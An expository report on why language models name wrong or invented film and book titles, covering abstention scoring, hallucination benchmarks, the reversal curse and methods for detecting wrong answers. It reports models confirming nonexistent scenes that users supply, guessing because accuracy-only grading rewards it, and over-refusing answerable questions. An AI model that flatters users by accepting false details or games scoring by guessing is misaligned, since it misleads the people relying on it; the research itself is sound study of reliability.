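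Unsolved forum requests are still useful for testing because a reviewer can spot some errors without knowing the right answer. The reviewer can check whether an offered title exists and whether the work contains the scenes the assistant describes. With these checks, the reviewer can count invented titles and embellished matches on the requests where people most need help, but can't tell whether a real, accurately described work is the one the poster remembers. To find out, the tester would have to reach the original poster, who may have left the forum years ago or may accept a wrong title because it sounds familiar.

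Models may have seen some of the findable requests and their answers in training, because TREC's film posts come from a dataset that has been public since 2021. TREC asks teams whether they are completely confident that this did not happen, and its records give the answer "no" for the Gemini run. A model that has seen the answers gets more titles right than it should and is unusually sure of them. In a test of declining to answer, this makes it look better at separating what it knows from what it doesn't.

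### Scoring two assistants

Suppose a test has 100 requests, 60 for findable items and 40 for absent ones. Assistant A always names a title. Assistant B names one only when it seems likely enough to be right. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is common.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Findable, right title | 42 | 36 |
| Findable, wrong title | 18 | 2 |
| Findable, declined | 0 | 22 |
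| Absent, wrong title | 40 | 2 |
| Absent, declined | 0 | 38 |

A benchmark like BLUR would contain only the 60 findable items, and assistant A would beat assistant B by 70% to 60%. On the full test, A names 58 wrong titles and B names 4. If a right title earns one point, a wrong title loses one and declining scores zero, A gets 42 − 58 = −16 and B gets 36 − 4 = 32.

B's abstention recall, the share of absent items on which it declined, is 38/40, or 95%. Its abstention precision, the share of its refusals that were about absent items, is 38/60, or 63%. A never declined, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. Both figures are necessary because an assistant that declined every request would have perfect recall but a precision of only 40%.

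Precision makes B look worse than it is, because it counts all 22 refusals on findable items as mistakes. B may have been unable to identify some of those items, in which case declining was not over-abstention. Asking B again and requiring a title would test this. If B then got 6 of the 22 right, those 6 refusals would be over-abstentions, and the other 16 would have spared the user a wrong title.

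With those 6 added, B would have 42 right and 58 wrong, the same as A. A and B could be the same model, with and without the option to decline. A benchmark that requires an answer every time cannot show this difference.

The mix of requests also affects the result. The test makes 40 of its 100 items absent for convenience, not as an estimate of how often people ask for things that an assistant cannot reach. If only 5 in 100 were absent and both assistants behaved as before on each kind of item, B would still score higher, with about 54 to A's 33. B's abstention precision would fall from 63% to 12%, while its recall would stay at 95%. Testers should therefore report results for findable and absent items separately, so that a developer can recalculate the totals for a different mix.

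Forty absent items is also a small sample. A score of 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%, so two assistants that differ by three or four refusals may have the same true rate.

### When naming a title pays

Taking off one point per error was an arbitrary choice. Let λ be the number of points that a wrong title costs, and let c be the assistant's confidence, meaning the probability that its best candidate is right. Naming the title earns one point with probability c and loses λ points with probability 1 − c. The expected score is

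c − λ(1 − c)

Declining scores zero, so naming pays only when this is above zero. Rearranging gives

c > λ / (1 + λ)

If λ is 1, the assistant should name a title only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% if λ is 3 and 90% if λ is 9. In TREC and BLUR, λ is in effect 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess is better than none. A developer who tunes an assistant for the highest score on those benchmarks will end up with something like A.

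On the 60 requests that B declined, a forced guess would have been right 6 times, or 10% of the time. A threshold of 10% corresponds to λ = 1/9, so under the rule A is the better choice only if a wrong title does less than a ninth as much harm as a right one does good. With only 5 absent items in 100, this break-even point rises to nearly a third, because fewer of the guesses would be for absent items, where no guess can be right.

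Some tests also award a point for declining when the item is absent. Declining is then worth a points on average, where a is the probability that the item is absent, and the threshold rises to (λ + a) / (1 + λ). With λ = 1 and a one-in-five chance of absence, the assistant should be 60% sure before it names a title. This scoring rewards an assistant for recognising absent items as well as for avoiding errors, but a large bonus in a test with many absent items would encourage assistants to decline too often.

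The threshold is only useful if the assistant's confidence is accurate. An assistant that reports 90% confidence but is right half the time will name titles it should hold back. Testers should also state the penalty, λ, in the instructions. Otherwise, an assistant that guesses at 40% confidence may be following a reasonable rule of its own. Running the test at two or three values of λ then shows whether the assistant becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

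The right value of λ depends on how a wrong title affects the person who receives it. A wrong match may waste half a minute of their time. If that warrants a penalty of a quarter of a point, the assistant should name a title whenever it is more than 20% confident. If the assistant has embellished the match, the person may watch the whole film before finding out that it isn't theirs. If that warrants a penalty of four points, the threshold is 80%. A test that records only whether the title was right would penalize both errors equally, so someone also has to check what the assistant wrote about the film.

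## Why models name a title they should not

Language models often describe things that do not exist, especially when a question assumes they do. Jung and Gonen (2026) measured this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with 62,411 names made by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they combined "Battle for" and "Wagner" into "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and asked each of 23 models about all or some of the rest. They counted any reply that did not decline as an error.

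Jung and Gonen tested six small open models on the full set. The models wrongly accepted 16.2% of the names when asked whether the thing exists, and 33.4% when asked what it means. Across all the questions, Gemma 3 12B gave an answer 73.3% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only 7.3% of the time.

The newest models in the study, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered questions about two subsets of roughly 1,000 names each, one of technical terms and the other of named things such as events. The table gives the share of replies in which the model did not decline.

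| Question | 3.5 Flash, terms | 3.6 Flash, terms | 3.5 Flash, named things | 3.6 Flash, named things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 6.8% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| What does it mean? | 37.0% | 41.6% | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| When did it start or happen? | 7.0% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| Where? | 19.2% | 27.1% | 21.6% | 27.7% |

The newer model did worse in seven of the eight comparisons. Both did far better when the question left open whether the thing exists.

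Even a refusal can contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 refusals by hand and found false claims about related things in 17% of them. An assistant that says it found no match and then suggests something similar could make the same mistake.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) ran a comparable test on 13 models from 2024. It used 8,000 names of species and medicines made by swapping words between real names, and 1,950 names of businesses, events and products made up by language models. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the swapped names and 19% of the others. All 13 models did worse on the swapped names, probably because an unfamiliar Latin name gives few clues about whether the species is real.

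The models that accepted the fewest made-up names often declined too many other questions. Llama 3.1 405B accepted the fewest, 7% on average, but it also declined 57% of the questions that Bang and colleagues had written from Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o declined only 4% of those questions but accepted 42% of the made-up names.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of problems. It draws on 20 datasets for a total of more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, some because they rest on a false premise and others because they lack necessary information. The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning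 but gave a definite answer anyway.

More reasoning does not always make things worse, though. When Jung and Gonen asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B what made-up terms mean, it gave a meaning 55% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 41% at the medium one. They counted only the runs in which the model reached a final response, and at the medium setting it often ran out of space first.

### A false name and a missing name

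In all the made-up-name tests, the researchers supply a false name and the model has to detect that it is false. In a tip-of-the-tongue request, the user gives a description and assumes that a matching name exists. If someone asks for the film in which Sinbad plays a genie, nothing in the request is unfamiliar, because Sinbad, genies and family comedies all appear many times in the model's training data. The request contains no false name to detect, so the first one in the conversation will come from the model.

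The error rates above therefore do not measure how often assistants invent titles. The real rate could be higher, because a tip-of-the-tongue request always assumes that the work exists, and models do badly on questions with that kind of assumption. It could also be lower, because a model can usually find a real film that roughly fits instead of inventing one. The answer would then be a wrong match, which these tests mostly do not measure. Jung and Gonen mention a similar case, in which a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" may explain the real death-inducing signaling complex without mentioning the switch. They did not count such substitutions as hallucinations but noted that a user would probably overlook them.

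Web search also helps less when a user describes a work than when they give a made-up name. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots that search the web first often correctly decline to answer, probably because a search for a made-up name finds nothing. But a description can match a real work. For example, a search for a 1990s genie film finds *Kazaam*.

Their comparison with rare things is more useful. They compared how often models declined questions about made-up names with how often the models declined questions about real terms and names that appear at most 15 times in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subset, the correlation between the two rates was 0.78. When they compared made-up names with common things instead, it was only 0.31. Models seem to treat rare and made-up things much alike, so a model's failure to recognise something is poor evidence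 that it does not exist. An assistant that doesn't recognise a title therefore has grounds to say "I cannot name it", but not "It may not exist".

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace errors like these to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If the training text never gave that birthday, the model can still complete a sentence about it with a plausible date, because it has learned the form that birthdays take.

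Their proof compares generating text with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a pile of texts, half of them valid and half of them random errors. Let |V| be the number of possible valid texts and |E| the number of possible errors. The model can sort the pile if we label a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

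generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's total probability for the texts labelled "valid" is from the true total. The last two terms are small if errors greatly outnumber valid texts and the model's probabilities are roughly right overall. A model that mislabels 10% of the pile must then produce errors at least about 20% of the time. If it cannot tell valid texts from errors at all, it mislabels half the pile, and nearly everything it generates will be wrong.

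The factor of two comes from the two ways of mislabelling a text. An error labelled "valid" has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model is too likely to generate it. A valid text labelled "error" has too little probability. If the model gives the low-probability texts roughly the right total probability, most of the probability missing from that valid text must have gone to errors.

In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share matters because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times.

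The link between a title and its plot is similar to the facts Kalai and colleagues studied, though they did not test titles. The plot of *Kazaam* appears next to its title on many web pages, while the plot of *My First Book*, a picture book that a parent was looking for on Goodreads, may appear on only a few. The proof suggests that models will make more errors with books like this. However, it applies only to pretraining, and later training can teach a model to decline. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

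### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Later training does not always teach this, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Most popular benchmarks, such as TREC and BLUR, give no more credit for a refusal than for a wrong answer. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 20 requests, it will score about 2 and name about 18 wrong titles if it always guesses, but score 0 if it always declines. A penalty for errors would change this, as it did for assistants A and B.

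On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined many and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer. If not, it declined to answer. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones. A developer who considered only accuracy would therefore choose the version without this check, even though it made more errors.

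The argument shows that guessing raises a model's accuracy score, but not how many wrong titles are due to this way of scoring. A model might guess for other reasons, such as having seen few refusals in its training text. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence in training itself by testing saved versions of Tülu 3, an open model, after each stage of its later training. Training on example responses and then on people's preferences generally made the model better at declining, although it got worse on questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded correct answers to maths problems and compliance with checkable instructions, made it worse at declining. This fits the argument well, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and the rewards had nothing to do with identifying films.

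### From plot to title

Even a model with no incentive to guess might fail to name a film whose plot it has learned. For example, it may summarise *Jake Speed* correctly when given the title but be unable to produce the title from the plot.

Berglund and colleagues named this kind of failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it as failure on an "order-reversed query about a relation learned in the forward direction". If the training text always puts A before B, the model practices predicting B from A but never A from B.

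*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether models fail to reverse facts because of the order of the training text or because they do not understand that one relation is the inverse of another. In controlled experiments with facts from a knowledge graph, which is a network of things and the relations between them, the models learned inverse relations but failed when they had seen a fact in only one order. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was almost the same in both directions.

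Applying this to films requires some inference. Encyclopedia articles, catalogue entries and reviews usually give the title first and the plot afterwards, and a tip-of-the-tongue request reverses that order. But on forums like r/tipofmytongue, the description comes first and somebody replies with the title. Models have probably seen many such threads about well-known films and few or none about obscure ones. If so, the reversal curse should be worst for obscure films, which are the ones people most need help identifying.

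A model can give a wrong title for reasons other than the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* warns that swapping the two halves of a fact does not always give a valid question. "*Kazaam* is a film about a genie" is true, but "a film about a genie" also describes many other films, so a model that names one of those has not failed to reverse the fact. To test for the reversal curse, a tester needs a description that fits only one film and a model that can give the plot from the title. Whether a model can recognise a name it failed to produce is a separate question, which matters more for checking candidates.

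The reversal curse can explain why the right title is missing from an answer, but not why the model offers another title when it could decline.

### Inside a model just before it answers

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are the numbers that a model adjusts in training. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. The team found the highest-scoring one that could begin a refusal, such as "Unsure", and the highest-scoring one among all the rest. The difference between them is the margin:

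margin = best score for answering − best score for declining

A margin of zero or above predicts that the model will answer. This prediction was correct in 97.6% of cases.

The team used both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones have no known answer, while others depend on a text that lacks the necessary information. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the answerable question would have the higher margin about 81% of the time. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin was still at or above zero, which means the models were about to answer even though they had some information that the questions were unanswerable.

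Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce the margin. A model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the parts of each layer add to a running total. The team attached an adjustable dial to every part and searched for the settings that best separated the two kinds of question. They then applied pressure to turn all the dials up and, separately, to turn them all down. In the typical model, the dials on about 5% of the parts resisted. Some of these parts pushed the model towards answering and tended to be in earlier layers. Others pushed it towards declining and tended to be in later layers, but they were often too weak to reverse the model's lean towards an answer.

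To test whether these parts affect the decision, the team strengthened them. Boosting the parts that favour declining by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Even a thousandfold boost did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions. Boosting the parts that favour answering tenfold almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions.

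Removing the parts that favour answering made the models answer more often, which does not fit a simple contest between two groups. Switches from declining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered switches the other way (3.4%). The models also became much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the removed parts also carry the information that distinguishes the two.

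This is fairly strong evidence about how small models handle unanswerable questions. The team changed the models and observed the effects, found a similar pattern in all ten, and checked that removing random parts did less damage. It is much weaker evidence about film titles. The study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not cover an assistant that names the wrong film when the right one exists. Some unanswerable questions are also easy to recognize, such as those about the distant future. A request for a film that nobody made looks just like a request for a real one, and a model may have no internal signal that distinguishes them.

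### Scenes that do not exist

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025), the study that began with ChatGPT's false scene in *Good Will Hunting*, provides the best evidence on embellishment. It tested five companies' models on 1,000 highly rated films and 1,000 frequently downloaded novels.

In one experiment, researchers checked that the model knew a film, chatted with it about the film's characters and scenes, and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". They then specified that they meant an explicit reference to Hitler. They estimated that 11.6% of the films contain one.

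In a second experiment, each model wrote two true and two false statements about every film. The team gave the statements back without labels and asked the model which were true. Finally, in a new conversation, a user presented the false ones as favourite scenes.

| Model | Confirmed a Hitler scene when first asked | Confirmed one by the second question | Went along with its own false scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
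| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | Very few |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 64.6% |

By the second question, GPT-5 had confirmed a Hitler reference in 67.9% of films. Even if those included every film that has one (11.6%), it was wrong about at least 56% of all the films. Across all twelve models in this experiment, including several older ones, the average rose from 41% after the first question to 53% after the second. Another language model did the counting, with some mistakes, so small differences between models mean little.

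Lack of knowledge does not explain the results of the second experiment. When Gemini had to judge whether its own statements about films were true, it was right in 94% of the cases where it gave a definite answer. It still accepted 59% of the false scenes when a user called them favourites. DeepSeek praised a failed escape by laundry truck in *The Shawshank Redemption* as a "gut-wrenching, underrated moment", though the film has no such scene. Nobody checked every "false" statement against the films, so some may have been true by accident, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

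GPT-5 did much better on the false scenes than on Hitler references. Perhaps a false scene often contradicts what the model has learned about the plot, whereas a passing mention of Hitler could occur in almost any film without changing the story. If so, small remembered details in a tip-of-the-tongue request are the most likely to lead a model to name a title it should not, because few plot summaries are detailed enough to rule out, for example, a scene with peanut butter.

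All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Dutta, Dutta and colleagues published a later version of the study under the same title, adding six open models, which did significantly worse than the commercial ones.

### Which explanation fits which error

A wrong match can happen when the model fails to recall the right title and then offers another one instead of declining. It may fail to recall the title because it never learned the item, or because its training text always gave the title before the plot and it cannot work back from the plot to the title. Grading answers only as right or wrong is a good explanation for the failure to decline, and the weak late signals that Nguyen and colleagues found may be how that failure happens inside the model. There is some evidence for each part, but combining them to explain wrong film titles is an inference. A wrong match can also be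 a reasonable guess. If the description fits two films equally well, a model that names one of them will be wrong half the time even without these faults.

The study of false scenes best explains an embellished match. In the *Pagemaster* answer, the chatbot added the paintbrush and peanut butter that the user had mentioned, much as models in the study accepted details that users supplied. This explanation assumes that a model will defer to a user's details just as readily when it has chosen the film itself. A tester could check by asking for the plot of *The Pagemaster* in a new conversation, without mentioning paintbrushes or peanut butter. If the false scenes disappear, they probably came from the request. If they remain, the model has probably learned the film badly.

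Invented titles fit the account of pretraining best. Titles follow patterns, so a model can easily learn what the title of a 1980s children's fantasy sounds like. But which of the possible titles belongs to a real book is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, and the model may never have seen it. Grading then encourages the model to offer a title anyway, because a made-up title scores no lower than a refusal. PhantomBench shows that models will accept plausible names that nobody has used, but the researchers made up those names. The titles that TREC teams dropped because they matched no article would be more direct evidence, since the models had produced them from a description alone.

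## Telling a sound candidate from a weak guess

A wrong title usually looks just like a right one, so an assistant has to judge its own candidate before it answers. To apply the scoring rule for tests, it must estimate c, the chance that the candidate is right, and compare it with the threshold set by λ, the penalty for a wrong title. In an experiment on naming words, asking models how sure they were was barely better than guessing as a way to estimate c, while signals that researchers computed from the same models did much better.

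### Words that models recognise but cannot name

The experiment comes from *Knowing Without Naming*, which asked six open 2024 models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to name 2,406 words (1,503 English and 903 Chinese) from their dictionary definitions. A language model first rephrased the definitions so that the models under test could not simply complete a memorised entry.

Each model had 21 attempts at each word. On one attempt, it always chose the most likely next piece of text. On the other 20, it chose at random according to its probabilities, so its answers could vary. The team counted a failure only if none of the 21 answers was acceptable. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and on 57% to 72% of the Chinese words, which were harder.

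When given four options, the models picked out most of the words they had failed to name. Among the English failures with a clear result, they recognised about 11 words for every one they did not. But when the options included a wrong word that loosely fits the definition in place of the right one, the models still chose that wrong word 29% to 41% of the time.

The better test was to give the models the first letter of each word they had failed to name. With the correct letter, they produced 62% of the English words, compared with 11% in twenty fresh attempts without it. With a wrong letter, the figure was 5%. The experiment could not fully determine whether the models remembered the word or searched among stored words for one that fit both clues. Either way, they knew many of the words they had failed to name.

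The result may not carry over to titles, because the team filtered out proper names. They also repeated the test on 300 facts that are not dictionary words: world capitals, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. There, the correct first letter or digit rescued only 2% of the failures that models had recognised, compared with 63% for English words. This is still weak evidence about names, because each model failed on only about 100 of the 300 facts and 90 of the 300 were multiplications, so few of the failures may have been names.

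### Evidence from trivia questions

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, came closer to testing recall of titles by using trivia questions, whose answers include people, places and works. They tested 16 open models without web search. When a model got a question wrong, they started its reply with the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer and let it finish. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made every model less accurate.

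The first token also reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with P can guess Paris without remembering it. To allow for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions of the same type and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They compared cases in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. Four models continued the correct token with more confidence than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions.

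In a further analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, this preference was strongest for a type labelled "work", which presumably covers books, films and songs. The correct starts won in 81% of those pairs, compared with 64% for dates. The analysis covered one model, and another language model assigned the types without a human check. Still, the result suggests that some wrong titles occur because the model fails to recall a title it has learned.

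An assistant cannot use the trick directly, because it would need to know the answer to supply the first token. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits, then choose among the 36 results by its own scores. At least one of the 36 was right for 64% of questions, but choosing by score raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. The model scored a correct start above most alternatives, but usually still below its own wrong one.

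The person asking can sometimes supply the cue. The Goodreads user who remembered a title "something like SOCIAL GRACES" had the first word of *Social Crimes* right. An assistant could ask whether the person remembers how the title begins, though the answer will hardly help if they remember only "The". The assistant should also try to identify the title without that clue, because a wrong first letter did more harm than no letter in the word experiment.

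### Signals that separate right answers from wrong ones

An assistant may be able to detect a wrong answer even when it cannot correct it. The usual measure of a detector is its AUC (area under the curve). If the detector gives each answer an uncertainty score, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

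A detector with an AUC of 0.8 is useful but still makes many errors. It might flag 70% of wrong titles and 25% of right ones. If 60 of 100 titles are right, it would flag 28 wrong titles and 15 right ones. An assistant that withheld those would name the other 57, of which 45 (79%) would be right.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, the team compared five signals on four of their models, in both languages:

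| Signal | AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | 20 answers |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.72–0.84 | One answer and one extra pass, with access to token probabilities |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 | One pass, with access to the model's internals and labelled examples |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 | One pass, with access to token probabilities |
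| Stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 | One short reply |

The assistant can get the model's probability that its answer is true by asking it to check that answer. After the model names a title, the assistant shows it the request and the title, asks whether the title is correct, and reads the probability the model gave to the token for "true" or "yes". Most commercial services do not expose these probabilities for every token. A developer without them can ask the question several times and count how often the answer is yes.

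A probe is a small program that uses the numbers inside the model to predict whether it will get a title wrong. The developer runs the model on many requests with known answers, saves the internal numbers from one layer at the end of each request, and records whether the model got the title right. A standard statistical method then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts failure. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass of the model over each request and can predict failure before the model writes anything.

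The probe seems to detect mostly that some words are hard for every model. The share of the other five models that failed on a word predicted a model's failure with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, far better than the probe did. An assistant can't use that signal, because identifying which models failed requires knowing the right answer. But a probe trained on well-known films may likewise learn which kinds of request are hard rather than whether a particular title is right.

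Sok and colleagues tested a signal that takes even less computation, the spread of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.83 across the 16 models. If a title starts with "The", the useful uncertainty probably comes at the next word.

The poor result for stated confidence may not carry over to a question like "How sure are you that this is the right film?", asked after the model has named one. The researchers asked for the model's confidence before it had tried to name the word, and they asked whether it could pick the word out of four options. The way models express confidence does seem to be part of the problem. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, they used between 3 and 19 different values, while their token probabilities took hundreds. Newer models may also do better. A developer should check a model's stated confidence against known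 answers before relying on it.

None of the five signals reliably showed whether a model would recognise the word it had failed to name. An assistant therefore can't tell from a high uncertainty score whether the model has learned the title.

### Comparing ten answers

Disagreement among samples is the easiest of these signals to use, because it needs only the model's text. The assistant sends the same request ten times in separate conversations, with random sampling turned on, and counts the titles. It can summarise the counts as an entropy:

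H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that give title i. If all ten answers agree, H is 0 bits. If all ten differ, it is 3.32 bits.

Suppose nine answers give one title and the tenth gives another. The entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. If the ten answers instead contain seven titles, with counts of 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is about 2.65 bits. One title clearly dominates in the first case, while the model is close to guessing in the second.

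The assistant has to group the answers before counting them. If the nine matching answers use three spellings of the title, three times each, a program that compares spellings will calculate 1.90 bits instead of 0.47. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains. For films, it is safer to ask for the year too, so that a remake isn't counted as the original. Refusals should form their own group. Nine refusals and one title also give 0.47 bits, but in that case the model fairly consistently gives no answer.

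A developer who finds entropy awkward can instead use the share of answers that give the most common title. In the word experiment, this did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.80 across all six models, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for entropy. It requires generating ten answers instead of one, which adds little computation when the answer is just a title, but much more if the model reasons at length each time.

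As few as three samples can help. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for academic references, ran each prompt three times and looked up the results in three databases. Of the references a model gave in at least two runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave in only one. The true rates are probably higher, because the matching was strict. When a model with web search checked 75 borderline references, it found that 71 were real.

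Agreement between models was an even stronger sign that a reference was real. References that at least three models gave were real 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for those that only one model gave. But Naser was testing whether a reference exists, and a real film can still be the wrong one, so repetition should work better for filtering out invented titles than wrong matches.

An entropy or a share of matching answers has to be converted into c. A developer can do this by running the assistant on test requests, sorting the titles by how many of the ten answers agreed, and counting how many in each group were right. If titles with nine or ten matching answers are right 80% of the time, c is 0.8 for that group, and the assistant should name them as long as λ is below 4. The test has to include a realistic proportion of absent items, or c will come out too high.

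### When every answer is wrong in the same way

The biggest weakness of sampling is that a model can make the same mistake every time. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Qwen2.5 72B was asked to name the belief that a country should run its foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but the right word was "unilateralism". The model picked that word from four options whatever order they were in, and produced it in all 20 attempts when given the letter U. The entropy of its 21 wrong answers was 0, the same as if they had all been right.

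*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one in which the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy detects such errors with an AUC of only 0.46, compared with 0.88 for other errors. A score below 0.5 is almost inevitable because the definition selects only errors with no disagreement between samples, while right answers sometimes vary a little.

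The same paper reports that these errors do not become rarer as models get larger. It also describes a test in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions many times each. Even when more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, which makes it easier for wrong answers to agree, so the figure for titles could be much lower.

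In the word experiment, asking a model to think step by step recovered 31 points more of the failed English words than trying again did, with five attempts each. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* finds that reasoning also makes a model's errors more consistent. A developer who lets the model reason for longer may get more titles right but a less trustworthy agreement score, and should redo the conversion from agreement to c after such a change.

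With titles, the worst case is probably a description that resembles something famous. If someone describes Sinbad's genie film, the assistant might answer *Kazaam* ten times out of ten. A description of a horse-drawn carriage going off a bridge would probably produce several different titles, and the assistant would notice that it was guessing, but not why it was guessing.

Asking a second model helps only partly, at best. Models tend to fail on the same words, so agreement between two models on a title is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

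### Asking about the title in a new conversation

An assistant can also test a candidate by asking about the title itself. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, developed this check for invented books and papers. They asked each of six models for 1,000 computer science titles. A web search for the exact title found nothing for 47% of GPT-4's titles, and the other models did worse.

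For each title, the researchers asked the same model in three separate conversations who the authors were, then had it rate how much the three lists overlapped. They borrowed the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. The model should name the same authors each time if it has learned about a real book, but will often make up different ones if it has made the book up. The researchers also asked it directly, ten times, whether the title exists and counted the yeses.

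For GPT-4, asking about the authors worked about as well as the best of the direct questions, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about the authors worked better. Combining both methods gave the best results for every model. Running all the checks on GPT-4's titles cost about $74, or seven cents a title at 2023 prices, which Agrawal and colleagues considered too expensive for practical use.

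All those models are long out of date, but one of the errors could easily occur today. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three conversations, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. If asked who directed a made-up sequel to a famous film, a model would probably name the original's director every time. A real book could also be mistaken for an invented one, because a model may know that it exists without being able to recall who wrote it.

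Later work on references suggests asking about more than the author. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes false references whose title, names and journal each look plausible but do not belong together. Some of the titles closely paraphrase real ones. Naser likewise found that most references that failed the database check were either real works that just missed the strict threshold or garbled versions of real ones. Only 6% bore no resemblance to a real work.

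For a film, the assistant could open three new conversations, give only the title, and ask who directed it, when it came out and what happens in it. If the plots differ, the model has probably invented the film or knows very little about it. The plot is likely to be the most useful question, because a model that is guessing is less likely to repeat an invented story than the name of a famous director. The model will often make up a story rather than refuse, just as models tested in PhantomBench made up meanings for invented terms, so the assistant should look for disagreement as well as refusals. Asking for the plot from the title also avoids the reversal curse.

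The new conversation should leave out the person's description, because models tend to accept scenes that a user mentions, but it has to include the title. *Knowing Without Naming* sometimes opened a new conversation with only a definition and asked for the first letter of the word. Models that had just named the word correctly gave the right letter only 34% to 46% of the time. One that had answered "adventure" now gave E, because the definition had led it to "escapade" instead. An assistant that repeats the description instead of the title could similarly check a different film.

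This check takes three more replies per candidate, plus a comparison, so it makes sense to run it only on the title the assistant is about to offer. It can expose an invented title, but it won't catch a real film that is the wrong match, because the model can describe that film consistently. To catch a wrong match, the assistant has to compare the film with what the person remembers.

### Checking the person's details one by one

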